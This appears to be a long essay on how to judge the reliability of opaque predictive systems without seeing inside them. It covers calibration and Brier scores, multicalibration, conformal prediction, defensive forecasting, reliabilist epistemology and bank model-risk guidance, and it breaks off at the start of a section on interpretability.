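Calibration alone does not make predictions useful. Suppose rain falls on 34 of 100 days. Forecaster A says 0.34 every day. Forecaster B says 0.9 on 30 days, of which 27 are wet, and 0.1 on the other 70, of which 7 are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only B helps anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

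The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects the difference. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A's score is (34 × 0.66² + 66 × 0.34²)/100 = 0.2244. B's is (27 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9² + 7 × 0.9² + 63 × 0.1²)/100 = 0.09. By the argument above, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

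To see where the difference of 0.1344 comes from, group the days by forecast. Let n_k be the number of days with forecast p_k, o_k the frequency of rain on those days, N the total number of days and ō the overall frequency of rain. Then

Brier score = ō(1 − ō) + (1/N) Σ n_k (p_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k (o_k − ō)².

The term ō(1 − ō) depends only on the weather. The middle term, the calibration error, is zero for both forecasters. The last term, the resolution, measures how far the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. A puts all the days in one group, so A's resolution is zero. B's resolution is 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.34)² + 0.7 × (0.1 − 0.34)² = 0.1344, which is the difference between their scores.

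A third forecaster, C, sorts the days as B does but is too cautious, giving 0.7 and 0.3 where B gives 0.9 and 0.1.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.34 every day | 0 | 0 | 0.2244 |
| B | 0.9 on 30 days, 0.1 on 70 days | 0 | 0.1344 | 0.0900 |
| C | 0.7 on the same 30 days, 0.3 on the same 70 | 0.0400 | 0.1344 | 0.1300 |

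Of the three, only C is miscalibrated, but C still scores much better than A. Anyone with C's record can also repair the forecasts by reading 0.7 as 0.9 and 0.3 as 0.1. A's forecasts can't be repaired in a similar way because they contain no information about which days will be wet.

If only 200 of the hospital's 10,000 patients needed surgery, a program that always answered "no surgery" would have matched the network's 9,800 correct predictions. The doctors therefore need to know how many of the network's errors involved patients who needed surgery and how many involved patients who did not, which they can find out without looking inside the network.

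### The prequential principle

The British statistician Philip Dawid made this kind of comparison the basis of a general approach to statistics, which he called prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". In Vovk and Shafer's *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he recalled that his work on calibration grew out of regular meetings with clinicians at the Royal College of Physicians. He saw little point in inferring an unknown average when nobody would ever learn whether the inference was right, and wanted statisticians to make claims about things they could observe.

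Davis gives two versions of Dawid's principle. Under the weak prequential principle, we should evaluate a forecasting system using only its numerical forecasts and the observed data, and ignore the algorithm that produced the forecasts. A forecaster who studies satellite images and one who consults tea leaves should get the same score if they issue the same forecasts.

Under the strong principle, a criterion for judging forecasts should depend only on whether the forecaster's probabilities match those of the process that generates the outcomes, not on what those probabilities are. Calibration meets this requirement in the long run, whether rain comes in long spells or independently from day to day, so a tester can use it without knowing any meteorology.

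Davis reproduces a reliability diagram, which plots the frequency of rain against the forecast probability. It covers 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts that one forecaster made in Chicago between 1972 and 1976. The frequencies follow the forecasts closely, and Davis thinks nobody could doubt that this forecaster was doing a good job. Some scatter is unavoidable. If the forecasts were spread evenly over the eleven values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, each point would represent about 256 forecasts, and a point near the middle could be 6 percentage points off by chance. To judge resolution as well, we would need the number of forecasts at each value.

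Tests of this kind do not require the days to be alike. *Prequential probability* (Vovk, 2009) describes a method in which a gambler bets against the forecaster at the odds the forecasts imply. Suppose a forecaster says 0.5 every day, but rain falls on 70 of 100 days. A gambler who starts with $1 and stakes 40% of his money on rain each day multiplies his money by 1.4 on wet days and by 0.6 on dry ones, and ends with about $3,700. If the forecasts were right, his chance of ever reaching that sum would be at most 1 in 3,700, so his winnings are strong evidence against them.

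Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that the prequential principle is rather vague and that he was as confused about it as when he introduced it. He also said that his results depend on forecasting one step ahead, with each outcome known before the next forecast, and that he did not know what to do about forecasting a week ahead. The hospital waits a year for each outcome, so it is much further from meeting this condition than a week-ahead forecaster is.

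The principle also applies only to evaluating forecasts that have already been made. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) asks why predictions that have been calibrated so far should stay calibrated. This is Hume's problem of induction again, and a good reliability diagram does not solve it.

### Overlapping groups

A system can be calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about particular groups. Suppose the network gives each of 1,000 patients a 0.2 probability of needing surgery, and 200 of them need it. If half the patients are men and 150 of the men need surgery, the correct probability is 0.3 for the men and 0.1 for the women.

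Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, rules this out for a chosen collection of groups. It requires E[Y | f(X) = p, X in S] to be close to p for every group S in the collection and every prediction p. The groups may overlap, so the same patient can belong to the groups of women, people over ninety and people with metal implants. A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average prediction in each group match the average outcome. A system that predicts 0.2 for half of a group and 0.6 for the other half satisfies this condition for that group even if the true frequencies are 0.6 and 0.2, respectively.

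A simple procedure achieves multicalibration. It finds a group and a predicted value for which the average outcome differs from the prediction, shifts those predictions to match the average, and repeats. A shift of size δ that affects a share w of all patients lowers the mean squared error by wδ². In the example, moving the men's predictions to 0.3 and the women's to 0.1 lowers the error from 0.16 to 0.15 among these 1,000 patients. The error cannot fall below zero, so the procedure must end if it ignores very small discrepancies.

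Multicalibration partly solves Reichenbach's problem of a patient who belongs to two classes with different frequencies. If the network is multicalibrated for patients with implants and for patients over ninety, a prediction of 0.3 matches the frequency of surgery among the patients in each class who received that prediction. The prediction may still be wrong for patients in both classes, unless that smaller group is also in the collection of classes and is large enough to check. Someone also has to choose the classes, and can define them only by features the hospital has recorded.

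### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues consider a tester who has more to work with than forecasts and outcomes. They imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives a patient's file with an outcome attached, which is either what really happened or the result of a simulated coin toss weighted by the program's predicted probability. If the board cannot tell which it has received, the program's predictions are, as far as the board can establish, as good as true probabilities.

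The formal definition uses a class of tests, each of which reads a file and returns 0 or 1. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable with tolerance ε if, for every test in the class, the probability of a 1 differs by at most ε between real and simulated outcomes. One test might return 1 if the patient is a smoker who survived and 0 otherwise. If the predictor overestimates survival among smokers, this test returns 1 more often for simulated outcomes than for real ones.

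The definition has four levels, which differ in how much access the board has to the program. Dwork and colleagues proved that every level has a predictor that passes, however complicated the process that produces the real outcomes. In the table, the size of a program is the number of elementary logical operations in it. The size of the largest test is s, the number of queries a test may make is q, the number of bits in a patient's file is d, and c is a constant.

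| Access | What the board sees besides files and outcomes | Related condition | Size of predictor that suffices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | Multiaccuracy | About s/ε² |
| Samples | The prediction for each patient in the sample | Multicalibration | About s/ε² |
| Queries | The prediction for any patient, real or invented | None known | About s × q^(c/ε²) |
| Code | The full program | None known | About d^(2^(c/ε²)), for tests of moderate size |

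The predictor stays fairly small at the first two levels but can become enormous when tests can make queries. If ε is 0.1 and a test may make ten queries, the factor is 10^100 even if c is only 1. Dwork and colleagues showed that some growth of this kind is unavoidable if a well-studied counting problem is as hard as computer scientists believe.

The counting problem concerns cliques, which are groups of people who all know one another. To count the cliques of five in a town, a tester can count the cliques of four among the people each resident knows, add up these counts and divide by five. A tester who can query the predictor can use its counts of cliques of four to check its count of cliques of five. This lets the tester check answers that would take far too long to work out alone, and a predictor that passes must be able to do the harder counting.

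Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores, such as those that American courts use, should at least be able to query the algorithm, not just see its past predictions. They also show that a predictor can pass at any of the four levels without being close to the true probabilities, so it is possible to learn an incorrect model that no efficient inspection can detect.

The last two levels break the weak prequential principle because the board uses either predictions for patients who never appeared or the program itself. The board still tests the program by comparing its predictions with outcomes. A board with the code may use it to find patients for whom the program's predictions are wrong, but does not have to explain why.

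### What a test of 10,000 cases supports

Suppose that the hospital drew its 10,000 test patients independently from one population. By Hoeffding's inequality, for any fixed system and n cases, the probability that the observed error rate differs from the true one by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to 0.05 with n = 10,000 gives t ≈ 0.0136. If the system made 200 errors, the hospital can therefore put the true error rate between about 0.6% and 3.4% with 95% confidence.

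The interval of 1.7% to 2.3% in the first section is narrower because it uses the fact that errors were rare and relies on a large-sample approximation. Hoeffding's bound uses neither and, like the law of large numbers, holds for a fixed system regardless of how the system was built.

The bound covers only the average over the population from which the test patients came. Even a test with no errors would leave an upper bound above zero. If 500 test patients received a prediction of 0.3, the same inequality gives the frequency of surgery among them to within about 6 percentage points. For a subgroup of 50 of them, the margin is about 19 points. A hospital that wanted to confirm calibration for dozens of groups at ten different predictions would need far more than 10,000 patients.

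### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a system's past errors to give a guarantee about its next prediction. Suppose a system predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital. An evaluator tests it on 99 past patients who played no part in building it and ranks the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is four days, each new patient gets a range of four days either side of the prediction. The range will contain the true length of stay with a probability of at least 90%.

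If the new patient is exchangeable with the other 99, her error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is at most four days. Cases are exchangeable if they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This is a weaker condition than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack, for example, are exchangeable even though each card changes the odds for the next.

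The proof does not depend on how the system works or how well it predicts. A poor system produces wide ranges, and a range of 0 to 60 days would satisfy the guarantee but be useless. The width of the ranges therefore matters in much the same way as resolution does for probabilities.

The guarantee also holds only on average, over patients and over the past cases used to set the range. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) explains why it may not hold in another population, even if the relation between X and Y stays the same. Suppose 80% of patients are routine and the range covers 95% of them, but it covers only 70% of the remaining, complex patients. Overall coverage is the promised 90%. If the hospital opens a specialist unit and half its patients are now complex, coverage falls to 82.5%, even though the range covers each group as well as before. Datta and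 colleagues recommend conformal prediction as a final check on a system's output, and advise against applying its ranges to new populations or updating them as if they were beliefs.

### Passing tests without knowledge

The most serious objection to this approach comes from within statistics. A forecaster can pass a calibration test on any sequence of outcomes while knowing nothing about what produces them.

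Perdomo and Recht's *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) begins with a simple case in which a tester checks only whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency of rain. A forecaster can predict 0 on the first day, then 1 after each wet day and 0 after each dry one. Her forecasts are the outcomes shifted by one day, so after T days the two averages differ by at most 1/T. If wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one, she is wrong every day and still passes. Perdomo and Recht call methods of this kind defensive forecasting, because the forecaster corrects past errors and does not try to foresee anything.

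Full calibration is harder. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (V'yugin, 2008) describes an example, due to David Oakes, that gives, for any forecaster who follows a fixed rule, a sequence on which she is not calibrated. It always rains when her forecast probability of rain is below 0.5 and never rains otherwise, so her forecasts cannot match the observed frequencies.

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that she can escape by randomising. Suppose she uses only the forecasts 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, up to 1. For each value she keeps a running surplus, which is the number of wet days on which she used the value minus the value times the total number of days she used it. The surplus at 0 can never be negative, and the surplus at 1 can never be positive. So if no value has a surplus of zero, there must be two neighbouring values where the lower has a positive surplus and the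 upper a negative one. If some value does have a surplus of zero, she uses that one.

In the second case she chooses between the two neighbours at random. If the surplus is +4 at 0.3 and −2 at 0.4, she picks 0.3 with probability 1/3 and 0.4 with probability 2/3, so that each surplus multiplied by its probability has the same size, 4/3. Rain makes the surplus worse if she picked 0.3 and better if she picked 0.4, and a dry day does the reverse. The net effect is the average, using her probabilities, of each surplus multiplied by the change it would undergo. This is (1/3)(4)(0.7) + (2/3)(−2)(0.6) ≈ 0.13 if it rains and (1/3)(4)(−0.3) + (2/3)(−2)(−0.4) ≈ 0.13 if it stays dry. The result is the same either way, and it is small because the two forecasts are close together. The surpluses therefore stay small compared with the number of days, whatever the weather, and a finer scale makes them smaller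 still.

A forecaster needs to randomise only because the calibration test treats 0.499 and 0.501 as completely different forecasts. Perdomo and Recht show that a forecaster can pass without randomising if the test changes gradually with the forecast, even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that cleverer tests do no better across a very wide class, and *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) reviews later extensions of his result. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is likely to pass a prequential test, then a forecaster who knows nothing can also be likely to pass it, whatever the outcomes. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who picks the outcomes. If the forecaster knew how the opponent picked them, she could announce the true probabilities and would probably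 pass. A minimax theorem, which allows the order of moves in such a game to be swapped, then implies that she has a single randomized strategy that does as well against every opponent. The proof shows that this strategy exists but not how to find it.

In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) describe a tester who wants to hire an expert. She offers $1,000 for a forecast, with a $10,000 penalty if it fails her test. Someone with no expertise who can pass with 99% probability expects to gain $900, so he accepts. The tester knows the result before any data arrive, and learns nothing about whether he is an expert.

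They also constructed a test that cannot be passed this way. The expert must submit a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every possible history. Because the test uses forecasts for histories that never happen, it breaks the weak prequential principle, as an audit with queries does. But for any finite list of processes that might be generating the data, an ignorant expert can still pass with high probability, whichever process is the real one.

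The ignorant forecaster also has limits. V'yugin proved that no computable strategy can stay calibrated on every subsequence of days that a computable rule might pick out, such as the days that follow two wet ones. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* describes a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. The test is designed for exchangeable data, so the assumption behind conformal prediction also helps here.

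### Resolution and rivals

This objection applies much less to the hospital's test than to a daily weather forecast. Every strategy above uses past outcomes to choose the next forecast, but the engineers fixed the network before the test and gave it no outcomes during the test. The network could still have been calibrated without telling patients apart, by giving every patient the same forecast, equal to the share of patients in its training data who needed surgery. The objection applies fully to a system that engineers keep adjusting as outcomes come in, because the adjustments alone can make it calibrated.

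In both cases the natural reply is to look at resolution. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* observes that methods that only correct past errors often settle on the overall frequency, as forecaster A does. The reply needs some care because *Predictions as statements and decisions* uses "resolution" to mean that errors average out among cases with similar information, which is closer to multicalibration for groups of similar cases. It gives a strategy that guarantees both calibration and resolution in this sense, whatever the outcomes. If the information has nothing to do with the weather, a forecaster can achieve this kind of resolution by giving the same forecast every day.

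By contrast, no strategy can guarantee resolution in the Brier score. Suppose someone decides the outcomes by tossing a fair coin. Any forecast p then has an expected squared error of 0.25 + (0.5 − p)², by the formula at the start of this section, so nobody can expect a score below 0.25. A method that works equally well on every sequence therefore can't be expected to score anywhere near B's 0.09. To get such a score, a forecaster needs information that separates wet days from dry ones.

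How good a score has to be depends on how predictable the outcomes are, which we usually don't know. A score of 0.2 might be excellent for earthquakes and poor for tides. So we usually compare forecasters on the same cases. B gave the actual sequence of wet and dry days a probability about 50 trillion times as high as A did. If A's forecasts had been the true probabilities, the chance that B would ever get so far ahead would have been less than one in 50 trillion, by the same reasoning as for the gambler. An ignorant forecaster therefore has almost no chance of pulling far ahead of an informed one.

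*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (2019) cites two 2008 proposals for testing forecasters against each other, one by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein and one by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart. It also cites a reply by Olszewski and Sandroni, *Manipulability of comparative tests*. As with meta-induction, the result of a comparative test depends on which methods are in the pool. The hospital should therefore choose strong rivals for its network, such as experienced radiologists and a simple formula based on age and medical history, and have them all predict surgery for the same patients before anyone knows the outcomes.

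## Reliabilism: trusting a process for its record and its tests

A statistician who follows the weak prequential principle looks only at forecasts and outcomes. People who rely on an instrument usually also want to know who built it, how they tested it and how similar instruments have performed. Reliabilism is a theory of knowledge on which all these facts can matter, even if nobody knows how the instrument works.

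### Process reliabilism

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism in 1979. In its simplest form, it holds that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who sees a cup on a table in good light is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about the retina, but someone who guesses that there is a cup in the next room is not, even if he guesses right. In Goldman's example, if a reliable espresso machine made today's good espresso, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but a good espresso made by luck on an unreliable machine gives much less reason to expect another.

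This gives the doctors a new answer to Hume. If the network does in fact tend to be right about scans like the new one, their belief is justified, and they don't need to reason from the old scans to the new one. Although process reliabilism defines justification, the doctors cannot see whether their own belief meets the definition, so they still have to look for evidence if they want to know.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, adapted the theory to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. A researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, even if she has not followed its steps, which are usually too many for a human to check. Unlike Goldman, they also expect her to give reasons for thinking that the methods she used to establish its reliability are reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods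 become segregated may start by scattering households at random over a map. If the program's random numbers follow a hidden pattern, the results are untrustworthy however carefully the researchers wrote the rest. She therefore needs a chain of reliable methods, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where it ends.

### The sources of reliability

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable, and regard verification and validation as stronger than expert knowledge. In verification, programmers check that the software correctly solves the equations of the mathematical model. In validation, they compare its results with measurements of the real system and judge whether the match is close enough for the intended use. The hospital can validate its network this way, but it has no close equivalent of verification. The engineers can check that the computer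 does the arithmetic properly, but they never wrote down equations relating scans to surgery, so they have nothing to check the network's settings against.

In robustness analysis, researchers build several different models of the same thing and look for results that the models share. Durán and Formanek's example is a comparison by Marco Ajelli and colleagues of two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One modeled individual people and their contacts, and the other modeled travel between whole populations. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second put the share of people affected 5–10% higher. Durán and Formanek think researchers are therefore justified in believing the timing. The agreement is weaker evidence than they suggest, because both simulations started from the same initial conditions, and an error in those would have affected both.

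Another source is the history of a technique. Programmers tend to keep techniques that have worked and drop those that have failed, so a new simulation inherits some of its techniques' track record. Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good history in one field may fail in another. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers reused software that had worked properly in Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the value for the rocket's horizontal velocity exceeded 32,767, the largest number the software could store as a 16-bit integer, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

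Expert knowledge is weak evidence by itself, because one expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic. But climate scientists have to give it more weight than most scientists do, because they have little data to validate their simulations.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and replaces the four sources with three types of reliability indicator. The table shows both versions applied to the hospital's network.

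| Source in the 2018 version | What the hospital could check | Type of indicator in the 2025 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification and validation | Whether the software does the arithmetic correctly and the predictions match outcomes | Technical performance |
| Robustness analysis | Whether networks with different designs give the same predictions | Technical performance |
| History of implementations | How well similar networks have done elsewhere | Technical performance |
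| Expert knowledge | Whether radiologists helped choose and label the training scans | Scientific practice |
| None | Whether outside researchers have reproduced the results, and what critics have found | Social construction of reliability |

Durán gives the indicators no fixed weights and says that an algorithm may be reliable in one place but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' best judgement. This is evidence of a local difference, but it doesn't prove that the system was wrong, because the doctors may have been mistaken.

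### What a score leaves out

Two systems with the same score can deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose two hospitals each have a network that was right on about 9,800 of the same 10,000 held-out scans. The first hospital's engineers built one network and tested it once. The second hospital's engineers built 500, tested them all on those scans and kept the best. If each of the 500 had a true error rate of 2.5% and their errors were independent, the best would, by luck, make only slightly more than 200 errors on the test. The second hospital should then expect about 250 errors in the next 10,000 cases. A doctor who knows how the engineers ran the test can work this out without knowing how either network computes its answers.

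Durán goes further and holds that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". His main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to distinguish criminals from non-criminals, using more than 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 for the area under the curve, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen photograph of a criminal above one of a non-criminal. Durán describes this as being right about 95% of the time, which is not quite the same. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had detected a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

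Durán still judges the network unreliable, because its design draws on no theory of crime. His verdict is easier to defend than this reason, since the test had two faults that a critic can find without any such theory. First, the difference between the two sets of photographs may have come from where the researchers got them. A new test could reveal this if one photographer took pictures of both groups under the same conditions. Second, the criminals in the data were people whom the police wanted or the courts had convicted, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the network could recognise someone who had committed a crime.

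The demand for scientific content also makes Durán's account depend more on an algorithm's internals than he intends. He wants evidence that engineers have built sound concepts and causal structures into the algorithm. The programmer of an ordinary simulation can point to the lines of code that contain them. Nobody writes such lines for a trained network, so an engineer might have to study its internals to find out whether it uses a sound concept.

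### Drugs of unknown mechanism

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London applied this point to opaque algorithms in a 2019 article. He argued that medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so careful tests of whether something works deserve more trust than an explanation of why it should. He concluded that a general requirement for medical algorithms to be explainable would be unfounded and could do harm.

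The comparison only partly helps the hospital. In a randomised drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, so they can measure its effect on patients. The hospital's test measured how often the network was right, but not whether patients do better when their doctors use it. To match the evidence for a drug, the hospital would need to show the predictions to some doctors and not to others, then compare how their patients fare.

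Aspirin also had a danger that its long record had not revealed. In the early 1980s, epidemiologists linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. They corrected the earlier record without needing to know the mechanism, by using a better-chosen comparison between the medicines that sick and healthy children had taken.

### Regulating by validation

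Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, want regulators to give more weight to tests of this kind. They classify AI systems by whether their outputs are valid, meaning reliable and consistent, and by whether people can explain them. Many deep neural networks are valid but opaque. They argue that explaining such systems may be expensive or reduce accuracy, but regulators can still test the outputs. They also point out that a plausible explanation of how a system reached its advice may lead people to accept the advice even when it is wrong.

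They propose that independent bodies test systems before and after release, with public datasets so that smaller companies can afford the tests. Developers would be liable for failures, and people would oversee sensitive uses. Developers would still have to invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant, so that validation does not become an excuse for opacity.

They compare the rules of several governments but give no figures for the cost of explanations or for the harm that validation has prevented, so the claim that validation is cheaper is plausible but not established. They also overstate the case when they write that validation "inherently ensures safety", because a test covers only the conditions under which it was run. They leave open how well anyone can assess the validity of a system that keeps changing.

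### The generality problem

Any particular use of a system belongs to many types of process, which may differ in reliability. Goldman recognised this difficulty for reliabilism in 1979, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman developed it in 1998. Suppose networks that read chest scans are right 94% of the time in general. The hospital's network is right 98% of the time overall, but only 90% of the time for patients with metal implants. When it reads the scan of a patient with an implant, all three figures apply. If a justified belief requires a process that is right at least 95% of the time, the doctors' belief is justified on one description and unjustified on the other two.

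This generality problem resembles Reichenbach's problem of the reference class, but it is more serious. A different class changes the weight of a posit for Reichenbach, while for a reliabilist it can change whether a belief is justified at all. Choosing the narrowest type does not help, because that type contains only the one scan. The process would then be either 100% or 0% reliable, so every false belief would be unjustified and every true one justified, whether it came from a lucky guess or a careful diagnosis.

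William Alston replied in 1995 that the relevant process is the function that actually leads from inputs to beliefs. This answer suits a frozen network unusually well, because the engineers have an exact copy of the function. But the function may be reliable over one range of inputs and not another, so someone still has to choose the range. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, whom Durán quotes, argues that reliabilists need a method for choosing it.

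Durán responds by attaching conditions to claims of reliability. A face-recognition system may be reliable as long as nothing covers the face. When people started wearing masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, its users should have suspended their trust until the masks came off or the developers had extended the method. This is sensible advice when the change is as visible as a mask, but it does not help with differences that nobody has thought of. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because the prescriptions for her pets were under her name. Few people would have thought beforehand to test the system separately on patients with sick pets.

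### The unusual case

A doctor often wants advice most when a case is unlike those she knows. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a track record is too coarse a guide in such cases. A system that scored 95% on a set of diagnoses may have relied on superficial cues that will fail in the new case. The doctor could look instead at its record on relevantly similar cases, but which cases are relevantly similar depends on the causal structure of the disease, and if she knew that, she would not have needed to ask. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she needs to know about the internal process that produced the diagnosis, because only something that persists from case to case can justify trust in a new one.

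The hospital could partly answer this objection by asking its doctors to mark the cases they find puzzling before they see the network's prediction, and keeping a separate record of those cases. If the network was right on 120 of 150 puzzling cases, its success rate on them is probably between about 73% and 86%. The hospital can collect this figure without knowing what causes the diseases, and it would be a useful warning to anyone who had relied on the overall 98%. However, puzzling cases may have little in common, and the network could be right about most of them but useless for one rare disease.

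Part of the objection concerns knowledge of diseases rather than of networks. A doctor who suspects that a blood clot is causing a patient's symptoms can look up the network's record on clots without examining its internals. Queloz and Beckmann's argument is strongest when the doctor has no such suspicion, or when the hospital has too few similar cases to assess the network's record on them.

### From a reliable prediction to a decision

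A justified belief in a prediction may not be enough for a doctor to act on it. Some writers hold that clinicians who do not understand a system's reasoning are not justified in accepting its output. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) that information about reliability can help clinicians justify accepting or overriding an output, and they cite a 2021 article by Durán and Karin Jongsma. But Durán and Jongsma held that reliability justifies only the belief and does not settle what the doctor should do. For example, a network may correctly predict that a patient will need surgery within a year, but her doctor still has to consider her wishes and the risks of operating now.

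An explanation does not close this gap either, because knowing how a system reached an output does not establish that the output is true. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge this point, which critics have raised, and defend explanations partly with evidence about outcomes. In one study, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when it highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced its output. Other studies found that explanations made people and systems perform worse together. A reliabilist can therefore treat an explanation like any other feature of a system and test whether doctors make fewer mistakes with it.

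In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) criticise Durán and Formanek for attributing reliability to the computation alone, even though the belief it is supposed to justify belongs to a person. For example, a rescue robot's screen might read "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another.

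The difference can be large enough to matter at the hospital. The network alone is right in 9,800 of its 10,000 predictions. If doctors overrule 100 wrong predictions and 200 right ones, they correct 100 errors and add 200, so the doctors and the network together are right 9,700 times.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the success rate needed for a process to count as reliable rises with the moral stakes. In a well-known example they use, a man remembers that his bank is open on Saturdays. He may know this if a mistake would cost him a small fine, but not if it would be disastrous. A simpler view is that his evidence is equally good in both cases and only the sensible action changes, as with Reichenbach's friend at the station. On either view, the hospital cannot decide whether 98% is good enough without considering the consequences of the errors.

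Humphreys made a related objection in a 2020 lecture, arguing that a single very serious error can undermine trust in a system even when it barely changes the success rate. Durán replies that the error might be bad luck, and proposes running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the error recurs, it is probably systematic. We learn little from this test when the network is frozen, because it normally gives the same answer to the same scan. Durán's stronger reply is that every system makes mistakes, so a rule of withdrawing trust after one serious error would require more certainty than any theory of knowledge can provide.

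Most patients and many doctors cannot assess this evidence, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them. Developers would give the certifiers a "construction model" that lists the system's main parts and describes how they fit together, what problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt concede that this brings back some transparency, because a certifier needs at least basic information about how a system works to anticipate its errors.

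### Model risk guidance for banks

US bank regulators already recommend that banks collect evidence about both how a model was made and how well it has performed. According to the consulting firm Protiviti (2026), the regulators' 2011 guidance listed three core elements of validation: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced that guidance with a shorter joint text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which keeps all three elements.

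In outcomes analysis, a bank compares a model's outputs with what happened. To assess conceptual soundness, it examines the model's design, assumptions, choice of data and developers' tests. Suppose a bank builds a model of mortgage defaults from ten years in which house prices only rose. The model may match outcomes from those years well, but a reviewer who examines the data will notice that they include no fall in prices. She can then question the model before prices fall and borrowers default.

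A review of conceptual soundness need not explain the model's internals. The agencies write that evaluating the theory behind a model may be important in some cases, but interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical in others. A bank could therefore follow the guidance while using a neural network that nobody can fully explain. The bank's evidence would be closer to Durán's indicators than to a causal explanation.

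In 2025, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel cited the Federal Reserve's guidance as an example of mandatory validation, but the current version sets no enforceable standards. The agencies that issued it say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to comply, although they may still act against unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional statistical models and some AI, such as a neural network that predicts defaults, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to request information about how banks use these systems.

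## The case for a causal explanation of the internals

A bank can follow the American guidance without knowing what its neural network would do with a borrower unlike any in its data. Advocates of causal explanation think users most need to know how a system would handle such unfamiliar cases, and doubt that users can learn this from a record of its past predictions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to provide this knowledge by finding the computations inside a trained network and intervening on the network to confirm them.

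### What counts as an explanation

In 2003 the philosopher James Woodward set out the conditions a causal explanation must meet. Suppose an engineer thinks the hospital's network predicted surgery for a patient because a certain internal number was 0.8. She must be right about that value and at least approximately right about how the rest of the network responds to it. If she sets the number to 0.8 herself, the network must still predict surgery. There must also be another value, say 0.1, that would change the prediction, and she must be right about what the new prediction would be.

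Engineers can test causal claims about a network's internals under unusually good conditions. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that researchers can read every number in a network exactly, set it to any value and repeat the experiment perfectly. An engineer can run the same scan through a network with and without a change to its internals, whereas a doctor can never see how the same patient would have done both with and without an operation.

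Engineers can list every arithmetical step a network takes from scan to prediction. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, more or less accept that such a list is a complete explanation. They argue that the standard philosophical accounts of explanation apply to networks as they do to anything else, and that extra steps make an explanation harder to understand but no less an explanation. On this view, people lack only a version they can follow. A list of a billion multiplications may meet Woodward's conditions, but a doctor could use it to predict the network's output only by carrying out all the multiplications. The case for explanation is therefore a case for short explanations, with few enough variables that a person can work out what the network will do before running it.

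### Copying an activation

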